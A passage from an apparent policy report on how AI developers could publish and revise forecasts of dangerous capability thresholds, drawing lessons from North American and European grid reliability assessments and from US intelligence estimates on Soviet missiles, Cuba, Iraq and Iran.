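| Training plan | Growth per month | Expected crossing | Safeguards |
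|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the next large run | 2 points | The following July | Ready six months early |
| Keep the present plan | 4 points | January | Ready just in time |
| Bring the next run forward | 6 points | November | Two months late |

The table shows executives the consequences of each choice. Bringing the run forward would leave the company without adequate safeguards for two months, and even the present plan leaves no room for delay.

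Outsiders also need to know how likely each plan is. If the forecasters give the three plans chances of 30%, 60% and 10%, and treat the dates as certain, the chance of a crossing by the end of January is 60% + 10% = 70%. A real forecast would include uncertainty about the dates.

Once the results are known, readers should judge the company on the forecast for the plan it actually followed. Otherwise, the company would get a worse score for acting on a warning. But the company could then blame any miss on a change of plan, so it should have to publish its plans in numbers before the outcome is known, and rerun the old forecast if it follows a plan it didn't list.

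Other people's reactions are harder to allow for. *Ignore the rate rise, worry about the forecast* (Pittaway, 2026) describes how traders raised their expectations for interest rates as soon as the war began in February 2026. UK mortgage rates rose by about a percentage point, which cost a typical first-time buyer an extra £140 a month, although the Bank did not raise its own rate until November.

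A published forecast of an AI threshold could also change behavior before the threshold is reached. Customers might prepare their defenses earlier, which is one reason to publish it. Rival developers might also speed up, and the company can't cancel that effect by changing its own training plan, because postponing its own crossing doesn't stop another developer from reaching the same capability first.

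## Tying a forecast to action: electricity grid assessments

An AI developer could publish a careful forecast on time, with its assumptions and past errors, and then do nothing about it. Electricity planners have long faced this problem, because a power plant takes years to build, so someone has to order it well before a shortage appears. Some of their forecasts lead directly to spending, while others are only warnings.

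### How NERC makes its forecasts

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a nonprofit regulator that sets and enforces reliability standards for the grids of the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. US law requires it to assess regularly whether those grids will have enough electricity. NERC published its latest ten-year forecast, the *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, in January 2026. The previous one appeared in December 2024, and NERC expects to publish the next in early 2027, according to T&D World's *NERC Analysis Indicates Reduced Risk in MISO Under Assumed Resource Additions*.

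Utilities and grid planners first forecast demand and list the plants they expect to open and close. Six regional organizations collect and check the figures for 23 areas. NERC's staff and a committee of industry experts then review them, and NERC's board has to accept the result.

For each year, planners forecast the peak, which is the highest demand at any moment. They assume average weather for peak periods, and NERC treats the number as a midpoint that actual demand is equally likely to exceed or fall below. On the supply side, planners assume that existing plants will be available about as often as in the past and that new ones will open on schedule. NERC counted about 92 gigawatts (GW) of plant closures through 2035. It left out another 65 GW that owners had announced but not formally begun. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

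NERC also publishes an assessment before each summer and winter. These assessments cover only the next few months, so they mostly concern plants that already exist. Larson (2026) reports in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* that the summer 2026 assessment found no high-risk regions. A draft had put three areas at elevated risk, down from six a year earlier, after nearly 59 GW of extra supply became available, according to Energy Central's *NERC Expects 'Positive Story' for Summer Assessment*. The summer findings are compatible with the ten-year warning, just as a low test score for today's AI model is compatible with a forecast that its successor will be dangerous.

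### Reserve margins and one day in ten years

Planners keep more capacity than they expect to need, in case plants break down or the weather is extreme. The *reserve margin* is the extra capacity as a share of peak demand:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

Suppose a region has 120 GW of capacity, expects a peak of 100 GW, and has a target margin of 15%. Its margin is 20 ÷ 100 = 20%, and it needs only 115 GW to meet the target, so it has 5 GW to spare. Planners then raise the peak forecast by 6%, to 106 GW. The margin falls to 14 ÷ 106 = 13.2%, and the region now needs 106 × 1.15 = 121.9 GW. Planners therefore know that they need another 1.9 GW to meet the target.

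Most reserve margin targets in North America rest on a standard of one day of expected shortfall in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. Planners simulate demand and plant breakdowns many times, count the days on which supply runs short, and find the margin that meets the standard. Under this fixed standard, the required margin for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast, rises from 18.6% in 2026 to 26.3% in 2030. An AI developer could likewise recalculate its safety buffer at every checkpoint without changing its risk threshold.

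A shared standard also lets outsiders say how severe a predicted shortage is. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times what the standard allows.

NERC gives an area a *high* risk rating if the area misses its own target, if simulations show more than 2.4 hours of shortage a year (24 hours in ten years), or if more than 0.002% of demand would go unmet. An *elevated* area meets those tests but could run short in extreme conditions. A *normal* area should cope even then. Here are five areas in 2029:

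| Area | Summer reserve margin | Target | Simulated shortage per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 18.9% | 23.9% | 9.97 hours | High |
| MISO (much of the central US) | 8.6% | 8.5% | 6.61 hours | High |
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | 30.8% | 13.8% | 3.64 hours | High |
| New England | 23.7% | 13.0% | 0.00 hours | Elevated |
| SERC-Southeast | 24.9% | 15.0% | 0.00 hours | Normal |

Texas has more than twice the margin it needs but still gets the worst rating. Its risk has shifted to the evening, when solar panels produce little, and a margin calculated for the peak can fail to reflect that. New England passes every numerical test in the table, but a long cold spell could leave its power plants short of gas.

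### Data centers and the demand forecasts

In its 2024 assessment, NERC expected summer peak demand to grow by 132 GW over ten years. A year later it expected growth of 224 GW, mostly because of data centers.

PJM's forecasts have changed even more. *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (Behr, 2026) reports that in 2021 PJM expected its summer peak to grow by 0.3% a year. The American Public Power Association gives the rate in the 2024 forecast as 1.6% a year through 2039. Utility Dive reports ten-year rates of 3.1% a year in the 2025 forecast and 3.6% in the 2026 forecast. Over ten years, growth of 0.3% a year adds 3% to peak demand, while growth of 3.6% a year adds 42%. In January 2025, PJM expected a peak of 220 GW in about 15 years, and a year later it expected 222 GW in ten (PJM, 2026).

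Planners can also overestimate growth. PJM's summer demand peaked at about 166 GW in 2006, which PJM (2026) still listed as the record in May 2026. A planner in 2006 who assumed growth of 1% a year would have forecast 202 GW for 2026. PJM's January forecast for summer 2026 was 156 GW. A region that had built for 202 GW would now have about 46 GW of plants it didn't need.

Data center developers overstate their needs too. The Texas grid operator found that new sites used much less electricity than their owners had requested, at least at first, and now cuts the requests by almost half in its forecast. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson argue in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) that the risk of shortages may be less severe than NERC thinks, partly because forecasts like these can overestimate demand.

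PJM has also become stricter. According to Modo Energy, PJM asks utilities each July for their large new projects, evaluates them in the fall and finishes its forecast in January. For the next few years, it now counts only projects with firm commitments, such as a service contract, and it discounts later projects because they are less certain. These rules, along with lower forecasts for electric vehicles and the economy, reduced the expected peak demand for every year through 2032, but the forecasts for later years rose.

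It is too early to say whether the cuts were right. PJM (2026) compared its 2025 forecast of demand from large new users with what they used that July. Across PJM's territory, the forecast was 7.7 GW and actual use was 8.2 GW, or 6% higher, even though some utilities supplied no figures. PJM lowered its near-term forecasts after that summer. One summer is weak evidence, and the new rules may still produce an accurate forecast for 2028.

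NERC's January assessment used none of PJM's revisions, because NERC had collected its data the previous July. PJM and the Texas operator had both prepared new forecasts in the meantime. NERC acknowledged that lower demand forecasts could shrink the shortages it was warning about.

### The wrong rating for MISO

In December 2024, NERC rated MISO at high risk of shortages from 2025 onward, the worst rating of any region. On June 5, 2025, David Patton disputed the rating at a conference held by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC in the United States. Patton heads Potomac Economics, the independent firm that monitors MISO's electricity market. According to Utility Dive, he said NERC had understated MISO's supply by more than 8 GW and counted plant closures that hadn't happened.

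Twelve days later, NERC (2025) announced that it had found mismatched data in MISO's submission. Neither MISO nor the regional organization that checks its figures had noticed the error. NERC accepted responsibility and promised better checks. It lowered MISO's risk rating to elevated for the next few years but kept it at high for 2028 to 2031.

RTO Insider's *MISO* (2026) explains the mismatch. NERC had compared MISO's supply in *unforced capacity*, which allows for breakdowns, with a requirement in *installed capacity*, which doesn't. Suppose the 120 GW in the earlier example falls to 110 GW after allowing for breakdowns. Comparing that 110 GW with the 115 GW requirement would show a 5 GW shortage, although the region has 5 GW to spare. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it tested a model without tools and compared the score with a threshold set for models that use them.

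The rating stood for six months, but the correction came quickly once someone with independent knowledge of the region challenged it. Because NERC had published more than a color on a map, Patton could name specific quantities that looked wrong. If an AI developer publishes only the month it expects a crossing, outsiders are unlikely to find such an error.

In January 2026, NERC again rated MISO at high risk, this time from 2028. State regulators objected, and the new dispute was over plants not yet built. MISO had created a fast track for connecting new plants, but FERC approved it in July 2025, too late to be reflected in NERC's data. NERC replied that the assessment was not a predictor of risk, according to RTO Insider's *NERC to OMS* (2026).

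NERC then ran the analysis again with about 25 GW of fast-track plants included. T&D World reports that if they all open on time, MISO's risk will be elevated in 2027 and then normal through 2030. But NERC did not update the demand forecast or allow for delays, which are common. RTO Insider reports that MISO had approved 76 GW of plants that were still unbuilt, of which 42 GW were at least three years late.

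A forecast that leaves out planned power plants overstates the shortage, but one that includes them can make a warning disappear before anyone has built anything. An AI developer should publish both versions, as NERC eventually did. One would show how well prepared the company will be with the safeguards it has today, and the other would add the safeguards it plans to finish.

### What happens after a revision

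PJM buys much of its supply in advance by holding auctions in which it pays plant owners to be available in a later year. Its demand forecast helps determine how much it buys. PJM's January 2026 report highlights the changes for three years because each feeds a different decision:

| Year | Change from the previous forecast | Decision that uses the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −2,564 megawatts (−1.6%) | A final auction to adjust purchases already made |
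| 2028 | −4,414 megawatts (−2.6%) | The main capacity auction |
| 2031 | −1,630 megawatts (−0.8%) | A study of which power lines to build |

The forecast years match the time each action takes. Nobody can build a power plant in a few months, so the 2026 forecast can only affect small adjustments. Power lines take much longer to build, so PJM plans them with the 2031 forecast. When the forecast changes, the amount PJM tries to buy changes too, without a separate decision about whether the revision matters.

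An auction can't buy plants that don't exist, however. PJM was already short of its reserve target for the year beginning in mid-2027. When it lowered its demand forecast for that summer by about 4 GW, the shortage shrank by more than half, to about 2.6 GW, according to Utility Dive, without any new plants. The lower forecast may well be more accurate, but anyone who has to pay for preparations has a financial incentive to prefer it. This is another reason for an AI developer to keep its executives from negotiating the forecast.

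NERC does not run an auction and cannot order anyone to build a power plant, so it depends on others to act on its warnings when new supply is needed. In testimony, its chief executive, Robb (2026), described its job as setting and enforcing standards, monitoring the grid, training staff and assessing risks. It can require some changes from companies already connected to the grid. For example, Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* lists a recent alert that mandates action on sudden losses of data center demand.

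Brattle's *MISO Resource Adequacy Needs and Impacts of the Proposed ERAS Process* (2025) notes that MISO cited NERC's 2024 assessment when it asked FERC in March 2025 to approve a fast track for new power plants. NERC corrected the assessment three months later. The request still made sense, because the corrected version showed high risk from 2028, when the first fast-track plants are due to open. If the error had been in the later years, MISO might have fast-tracked plants it didn't need.

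The US Department of Energy has responded differently, ordering several coal plants in MISO's territory to stay open past their retirement dates for 90 days at a time. Patton called these orders "probably the most significant" consequence of NERC's assessment and argued that none of them was needed. Patton thinks people look at the colors on NERC's map and don't read the report. The department may have had good reasons in particular cases. But NERC's rating comes with no agreed response, so officials who want to act on it must choose one themselves, and others can dispute the choice.

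A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator cut power to large new users, such as data centers, during an emergency, which requires no construction. Largely because of this law, the operator now counts on being able to reduce demand by 13.3 GW in summer 2026, up from 2.7 GW in the previous assessment. An AI developer could similarly arrange in advance to restrict access to a model if it reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The developer would have to tell customers beforehand, as Texas did, so that they could plan for the interruption.

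### Europe's assessment and the regulator's veto

The European Union ties its yearly forecast more closely to the law. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, looks up to ten years ahead and estimates how many hours a year each country will run short of electricity. According to ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, each country sets its own limit on those hours. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the country has grounds to pay power plants for staying available. If neither the European assessment nor a national one finds a problem, EU law restricts those payments.

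ACER has to approve the European forecast. It rejected the first edition (ACER, 2022) and the second (ACER, 2023). ACER says the 2023 edition was the first to pass in three years. The rejections pressed ENTSO-E to improve its methods but left Europe without an approved forecast in the meantime. They also had little immediate effect on some countries. Germany's regulator said the first rejection had "no further impact" there, according to Table.Media's *BNetzA* (2022).

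ACER can also amend a forecast, as it did with the 2025 edition. ENTSO-E had given a range for each country, based on two ways of modeling how cautious investors are. For Portugal in 2028, the range was 1 to 6 hours of shortage and the country's limit was 1.46 hours, so the forecast didn't show whether Portugal would exceed its limit. In *Decision No 06/2026 on the European Resource Adequacy Assessment for 2025* (2026), ACER ruled that a forecast with legal consequences must give each country one clear result. It removed the upper figures, which it also considered less robust.

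ENTSO-E and the Portuguese government objected that the range showed real uncertainty. Six national regulators wanted to keep the upper figures as extra information without legal force. They had a good point, since a country that sees only "1 hour" may not realize how much depends on one assumption about investors. But ACER (2026) also warned that flaws in ENTSO-E's models could systematically overstate shortages and lead to "unnecessary or costly market interventions."

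A developer that publishes probabilities can make it clear whether a forecast requires action without hiding the uncertainty. ENTSO-E gave two results without saying how likely each was. If it had reported a 30% chance of exceeding Portugal's limit, a legal cutoff of, say, 20% would have made it clear that action was required.

Outside review takes time, and the delay matters more for AI than for electricity grids. ENTSO-E submitted the forecast on December 17, 2025. ACER had three months to decide and took a little over four. Slovakia's regulator would prefer a forecast every two years, for more stable results and better use of staff. That interval may suit power plants but is far too long for AI. An outside reviewer of a quarterly AI forecast would need to finish within a few weeks, and the company should begin its preparations during the review.

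### Linking an AI forecast to preparations

In November 2026, New York's grid operator forecast a shortage of about 225 megawatts beginning in 2033 and growing to 1,850 megawatts by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). Planners can use this forecast because it specifies how large the shortage is expected to be and when it is expected to begin.

An AI developer should list its preparations in advance, with the time each one takes, and commit to starting each when the forecast reaches a stated level. Suppose the invented company publishes a forecast every three months. As with the safety buffer, the period to check is the lead time plus the three months until the next forecast. The company starts work on a preparation if the chance of a crossing in that period is above 10%:

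| Preparation | Lead time | Period to check | Chance in April's forecast | Chance in July's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test of the safeguards | 1 month | 4 months | 1% | 4% |
| Filters and human reviewers | 3 months | 6 months | 3% | 15% |
| Stronger security for model weights | 6 months | 9 months | 8% | 40% |

In April the company does nothing new. In July it has to start on the security work and the filters, while the outside test can wait at least until October. The company should name who is responsible for each item and set aside the money beforehand, so that a budget dispute can't use up the lead time.

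The forecast should also determine how much the company prepares. Suppose it expects 10 million conversations a day, its filters flag one in 10,000, and a reviewer can check 50 a day. It then has 1,000 flagged conversations a day and needs 20 reviewers. If a new forecast doubles the expected use, it needs 40. As with the 1.9 GW in the grid example, an outsider can check this figure by counting the reviewers and seeing whether the company has enough.

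If a forecast of 10% automatically triggers an expensive project, the company has a reason to publish 9%. Independent forecasters and an outside reviewer with the power to amend the number would help, as would dividing the response into smaller steps. PJM's purchases rise and fall with its forecast, so a small change in the forecast has a small effect. The company could start designing the security work at 5%, order equipment at 10% and put most of its security staff on the project at 20%, so that it would gain less from understating any one forecast.

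Forecasts can also fall. If October's forecast puts the chance at 7%, the company may be tempted to stop the grid assessment. The assessment should start automatically, but stopping it should require a decision and published reasons, because the next forecast could easily rise again and lost months are harder to recover than money.

### The missing standard

The 10% limit in the table is invented, and no AI regulator or industry body has agreed on a real one. Grid planners have a standard of one day in ten years. That standard is partly a convention, and European countries choose their own limits, but each region's limit applies to everyone in it and plant owners can't change it. AI developers choose their own thresholds, and none of the rules now in force sets an acceptable chance of crossing one without safeguards.

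The acceptable chance of being unprepared should be much lower for the worst AI risks than for electricity shortages, so developers couldn't simply use the grid's figure. Grid operators can usually cut power to some customers for a few hours during a shortage and then restore it, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, switching the model off won't undo that. There is also no history of such events from which to calculate an acceptable chance.

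It is also harder to tell when an AI developer has done enough. A region that is short by 1.9 GW can close the gap with 1.9 GW of reliable capacity, but twenty reviewers may be the right number for the expected workload and still miss a critical conversation. Developers would have to count their safeguards and also test whether they work.

Even with a standard, people argue about ratings that go beyond it. When NERC lowered MISO's risk rating to "elevated", Patton asked what the risk was elevated compared to, since MISO already met the one-in-ten standard, and would have called it moderate to low. But both sides could still refer to the same number. AI regulators could begin with a modest version of such a standard, such as a maximum 5% chance that any developer's model crosses a given threshold before that developer's safeguards are ready. The first figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but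 it would let outsiders compare developers and stop each company from choosing its own limit after seeing its forecast.

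## Explaining a changed judgment: intelligence estimates

People who have spent money because of one forecast will want to know why the next one is different. American intelligence agencies have had to explain such changes to presidents since the early 1950s, often while the countries they were assessing hid the relevant facts. Their most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgment on a question such as whether Iran is building a nuclear weapon.

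### How agencies write and update an estimate

Senior officials, military leaders and the chairs of congressional committees can request an estimate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, can also start one itself. The council belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI's *Iran* (2007) lists the steps that follow:

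1. An officer of the council circulates terms of reference, which set the questions, the drafters and the schedule.
2. One or more analysts write a draft, and the council criticizes it.
3. Representatives of the agencies go through the text line by line and decide how confident they are in each main judgment. Meanwhile, the clandestine service checks that the draft doesn't rely on discredited sources.
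4. The heads of the agencies approve the estimate, and officials brief the president.

An intelligence estimate usually takes at least several months to produce. Agencies that disagree can put their own view in the text or a footnote, though the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* notes that the conclusions count as the Director's official position.

None of these steps sets a date for the next estimate. The agencies can write a new one, as the CIA did in August 1962 to update a March estimate on Cuba. They can send a *memorandum to holders*, which *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) defines as an update that takes in new information without reassessing everything. Or they can return to a subject regularly, as they did with Soviet missiles.

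The yearly public threat assessment is closer to a reforecasting checkpoint, because US law now requires the Director to give it to Congress by early February. Directors presented similar assessments before the law required them. Treverton points out that in January 2012, James Clapper repeated the previous year's judgment on Iran's nuclear intentions almost word for word. Congress learned from this that the agencies still held that view. However, the assessment covers the whole world, so it can't examine any one question as thoroughly as an estimate does.

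### The rule on explaining changes

Since 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203 has set standards for analysis at all U.S. intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence University traces it to a 2004 law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and a badly mistaken estimate on Iraq. Under the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts must state whether each major judgment is new, consistent with earlier published analysis or a change from it. They must also make clear how new information or different reasoning led to the judgment. The explanation can be short but shouldn't be boilerplate.

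Analysts also have to state any assumption the whole argument depends on, and what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should name signs that would change their minds. An AI developer could do the same, and revise its forecast outside the regular schedule if those signs appeared.

Two parts of the directive would suit AI forecasts less well. It lets analysts skip any mention of unchanged judgments in recurrent products, such as daily crisis reports. That saves time in a daily report, but a developer that forecasts twice a year can easily add a sentence confirming that it reviewed them. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". A forecast could rise from 56% to 79% and still be called "likely", so a developer should publish the number.

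### How the missile estimates fell

In February 1960, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on launchers by mid-1961. By September 1961, they thought it had working launchers for only 10 to 25.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Views of particular agencies |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Army and Navy: about 140; Air Force: 185 |
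| August 1960 | 150 | Army and Navy: 50; Air Force: 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | From "a few" to 125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (current strength) | Air Force: about 50 |

In the first estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, analysts who had seen very little of the Soviet program worked out how many missiles Soviet planners would want. They admitted that the answer was very sensitive to their assumptions. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the declassified text.

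Six months later, the agencies re-examined all the evidence and still couldn't positively identify any operational launch site. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* describes three possible Soviet programs and names the officials who favored each. The Director of Central Intelligence chose the middle one, which the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) put at 150 missiles in mid-1961. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence pointed to a small program, and that colleagues who dismissed that evidence as insufficient were overestimating.

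The Army was closer to the truth, though its estimate of 50 was still too high. Finding nothing is stronger evidence of absence when the search has been thorough. By September 1961, the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. If the Soviets had scattered ten launch complexes at random across those areas, the chance that all ten lay in the unseen half would have been 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

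The largest correction came outside the regular schedule, three months after the June estimate. On September 6, the CIA's acting director, Gen. Cabell, told the White House that the June figure was "probably too high", without waiting to consult the other agencies. *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* traced the error to the CIA's assumption that the Soviets were steadily deploying their first type of ICBM. The CIA now thought they had found that missile too cumbersome, built only a few and moved on to a better one.

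The formal revision followed that month and let readers see which judgments had changed, which had not and which the analysts had yet to review. In its first sentence, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) attributes the "sharp downward revision" to new information and adds that the same information supports the earlier estimate of medium-range missiles. The analysts also cut their forecast for mid-1963 to 75–125 ICBM launchers and declined to forecast further ahead until they had reviewed the rest of their reasoning.

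The Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs, dissented again and forecast about 250 launchers for mid-1963. Because the estimate named the Air Force as the dissenter, readers could take its institutional interest into account and later check how accurate its forecast was.

After correcting an overestimate, the agencies erred in the other direction. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that their 1960s forecasts generally underestimated the future size of Soviet missile forces, especially several years ahead.

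### Cuba and the missing revision

On September 19, 1962, the agencies approved a special estimate on the Soviet military buildup in Cuba. They concluded that installing medium-range nuclear missiles on the island would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" (CIA, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, 1962). On October 14, an American spy plane photographed missile sites there.

Sherman Kent, who ran the board that produced the estimate, later defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He argues that the analysts asked the right question and had no good evidence of missiles when they answered it. Of the thousand or more reports from observers in Cuba, the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have made analysts stop and think, but none had arrived by September 19.

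Some did arrive before October 14, as did a photograph of a Soviet ship carrying crated bombers. Kent gave two reasons for not revising the estimate. The new evidence would have justified only softer wording and a warning about a possible threat, and he doubted that either would have moved the government to act. Officials were also receiving the raw reports through a separate daily service.

Kent's board reopened an estimate only if the subject still mattered and firm new evidence pointed to a significant change. It would not normally reopen one to change a "probably" to an "almost certainly". The board produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, and Kent feared that a looser rule would mean revising some of them almost daily.

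That worry is fair, but the rule sets the bar too high for severe risks. Suppose an AI developer has promised to start work on stronger security when the chance of a crossing exceeds 10%. If the estimate rose from 5% to 15%, a crossing would still be "very unlikely" in the directive's terms, and the evidence might be weak, but the company would have to begin months of work. A revision rule should depend on whether the new number would change what someone does.

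Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds a different fault in the judgment, which rested on an assumption that the Soviets understood how angry Americans were about Cuba. Smith sees no sign in Kent's account that anyone tested this assumption. Stating it openly might not have changed the conclusion, but it could have led the analysts to qualify their prediction.

The Director of Central Intelligence, John McCone, had doubts about the estimate's conclusion on missiles. The day after the agencies approved it, he cabled from abroad to urge "most careful consideration" of that conclusion. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 2559 to McCone* gives his reason: a base in Cuba would be so useful to the Soviets in bargaining elsewhere that they might take an unexpected risk. A memorandum to holders could have recorded his disagreement for every reader, even without new evidence.

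### Iraq and inherited assumptions

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found none. As Treverton recounts, a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons, and a Senate committee found that the CIA's leaders had not encouraged analysts to challenge their assumptions.

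Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had deceived inspectors after its defeat in 1991, so it was reasonable at first to suspect that it was hiding more. But when each new assessment builds on the last, analysts can gradually come to treat a suspicion as a fact. Suppose an analyst concludes that a country probably kept its old weapons program (80%). A second concludes that, if so, a new factory probably belongs to that program (80%). A third concludes that, if so, the factory is probably already producing weapons (80%). The chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the third analyst treats the first two judgments as settled, he or she will report 80%.

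Frequent revision doesn't fix this and may make it worse, because ten reports that share one assumption can look like ten confirmations of it. An AI developer might assume in its first forecast that its tests bring out nearly everything a model can do, then copy that assumption into every later forecast. At each full forecasting round, the developer should list the assumptions it has carried over and when each was last tested.

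### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The agencies tried to apply this lesson in their next prominent estimate, writing in bold type that it "does not assume that Iran intends to acquire nuclear weapons". Congress had required the estimate and an unclassified summary by early 2007 (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

The deadline passed without an estimate. According to Treverton, by June the analysts had a nearly finished draft that essentially confirmed their 2005 judgments. Then important new intelligence arrived, and they spent months checking it, partly in case Iran had planted it. They also wrote an annex of other possible explanations. If they had published in June, they would have reaffirmed a judgment they reversed in November. A developer in that position should still publish on the promised date, with a note about the evidence it is checking.

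At the end of the published summary, ODNI printed the main judgments of 2005 and 2007 in adjacent columns. Slightly condensed, and with a question added to each row, the table looks like this:

| Question | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Is Iran trying to build a nuclear weapon? | It is determined to (high confidence) | It halted its weapons program in fall 2003 (high confidence) and had not restarted it by mid-2007 (moderate confidence); its present intentions are unknown |
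| When could it succeed? | It is unlikely to make a weapon before the early to middle 2010s (moderate confidence) | It could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in 2010–2015 (moderate confidence) |
| What is the earliest date? | Enough nuclear material by the end of the decade, if progress speeds up | Enough highly enriched uranium in late 2009, but this is very unlikely (moderate confidence) |

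The table also records a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which thought Iran was unlikely to have enough uranium before 2013, because of foreseeable technical and management problems. The dissent is useful because it includes both a different date and a reason.

In the second row, the 2005 forecast is about making a weapon, while the 2007 forecast is about an earlier step, making the uranium for one, so a reader can't tell exactly how far the date moved. The table also doesn't include the reason the first judgment changed. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, complained that the public could not know what had prompted the reversal, because the summary left out the evidence.

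### How the change drowned out the rest

The reaction centered on the summary's opening statement, made with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program. President George W. Bush called it "eye-popping". Iran's president declared a great victory, and Bush thought support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China. Some of Bush's critics took the estimate as proof that the administration had exaggerated the threat, while some supporters accused the analysts of trying to influence policy.

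Much of this argument left out what had stayed the same. The analysts explained in a footnote that "nuclear weapons program" meant weapon design and secret uranium work. Iran was still openly enriching uranium, which was the slowest step toward a bomb and the main target of the sanctions. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, stressed that the timeline for producing enough uranium had not changed.

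According to Treverton, the agency heads led with the halt because they thought it was very important, and this also met the new directive's requirement to draw attention to changes. A rule meant to make revisions clearer therefore helped make this one misleading. The judgment itself held up, and senior intelligence officials were still repeating it in early 2012.

An AI developer could cause the same confusion. Suppose new tests show that its models are worse than expected at designing dangerous viruses, but are still on course to help novices make known viruses within a year. If the company opens with the first result, readers may think the biological risk has fallen. The company should begin with the date that determines when safeguards are due, then explain which judgments behind that date changed.

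### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

These cases are famous partly because they went wrong or caused a dispute, so they are a poor guide to the usual quality of intelligence forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a more ordinary sample of 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. The unit's analysts had assigned numbers to their probability terms, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". Experts on each subject then determined what had happened.

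The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score, doubled to match the forecasting tournament's scale, was about 0.15, compared with 0.36 for the tournament's average untrained forecaster. The two groups answered different questions, so the analysts' lower score doesn't show that they were better forecasters.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. On average, their probabilities were off by 12.7 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes cut this to 4.6 points by moving forecasts toward the extremes, for example from 75% to 90% and from 25% to 10%. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones.

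The results have other limits. About 20% of the forecasts with numbers were worded too vaguely to be judged clearly right or wrong, and Mandel and Barnes left them out of the main results. About 16% of all the forecasts had no number because analysts had used words like "could" or "might". Treating either group as partly or wholly uncertain made the average score worse, but it remained good. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) again found good accuracy, but could use only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts.

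Most important for AI, the forecasts in the first study covered events no more than about a year ahead. They also concerned world politics, where predicting no change is often right. The study supports keeping numerical scores, since the unit could not have discovered that it was too timid without them. It doesn't test whether explaining changes makes forecasts more accurate.

### A revision note for an AI forecast

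A developer could explain its revision on a single page. The invented company's note for July might contain this table:

| | January | July | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected crossing | In 24 months | In 6 months | A year earlier than forecast |
| Best test score | 32 | 56 | Evidence: new test results |
| Assumed growth | 2 points a month | 4 points a month | Assumption: progress will stay at its recent pace |
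| Method | Straight line | Straight line | Nothing |
| Risk threshold | 80 | 80 | Nothing |
| Dissent | None | One of five forecasters expects 3 points a month and a crossing in 8 months | This forecaster thinks the last training run was unusually large |

The company can also show how much each change mattered. At the old growth rate, a score of 56 would put the crossing 12 months away, six months earlier than the January forecast. Doubling the growth rate brings it forward by another six months. This split depends on the order of the steps. If the company changed the growth rate first and then added the new score, the growth rate would account for nine months and the score for three. The company should therefore use the same order every time, so that it can't choose the explanation it prefers.

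If the company finds a better method for getting performance out of its models, part of a higher score may reflect the new method. Retesting January's model with that method would show how much. A company that switches to a new test should publish results from both tests at least once so that readers can compare its old forecasts with its new ones.

The note should also include the first forecast for the same event, because a series of modest revisions can add up to a large one. A reader who compared only the June and September missile estimates would have missed most of the fall since February 1960. The changelogs that the EU's code requires could include all this information, but they currently record changes to a company's framework, not the reasons its forecasts changed.

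Dissent is easier for intelligence agencies than for a company's forecasters, because an agency can disagree without singling out one employee. A developer could attribute a dissent to a team or to "one of five forecasters" instead of a named person. It should still publish the dissenter's number and reason, and score both forecasts when the outcome is known. ODNI also has an independent ombuds who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. A developer needs a similar role if its forecasters report to the executives planning the next release.

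### When the evidence is secret

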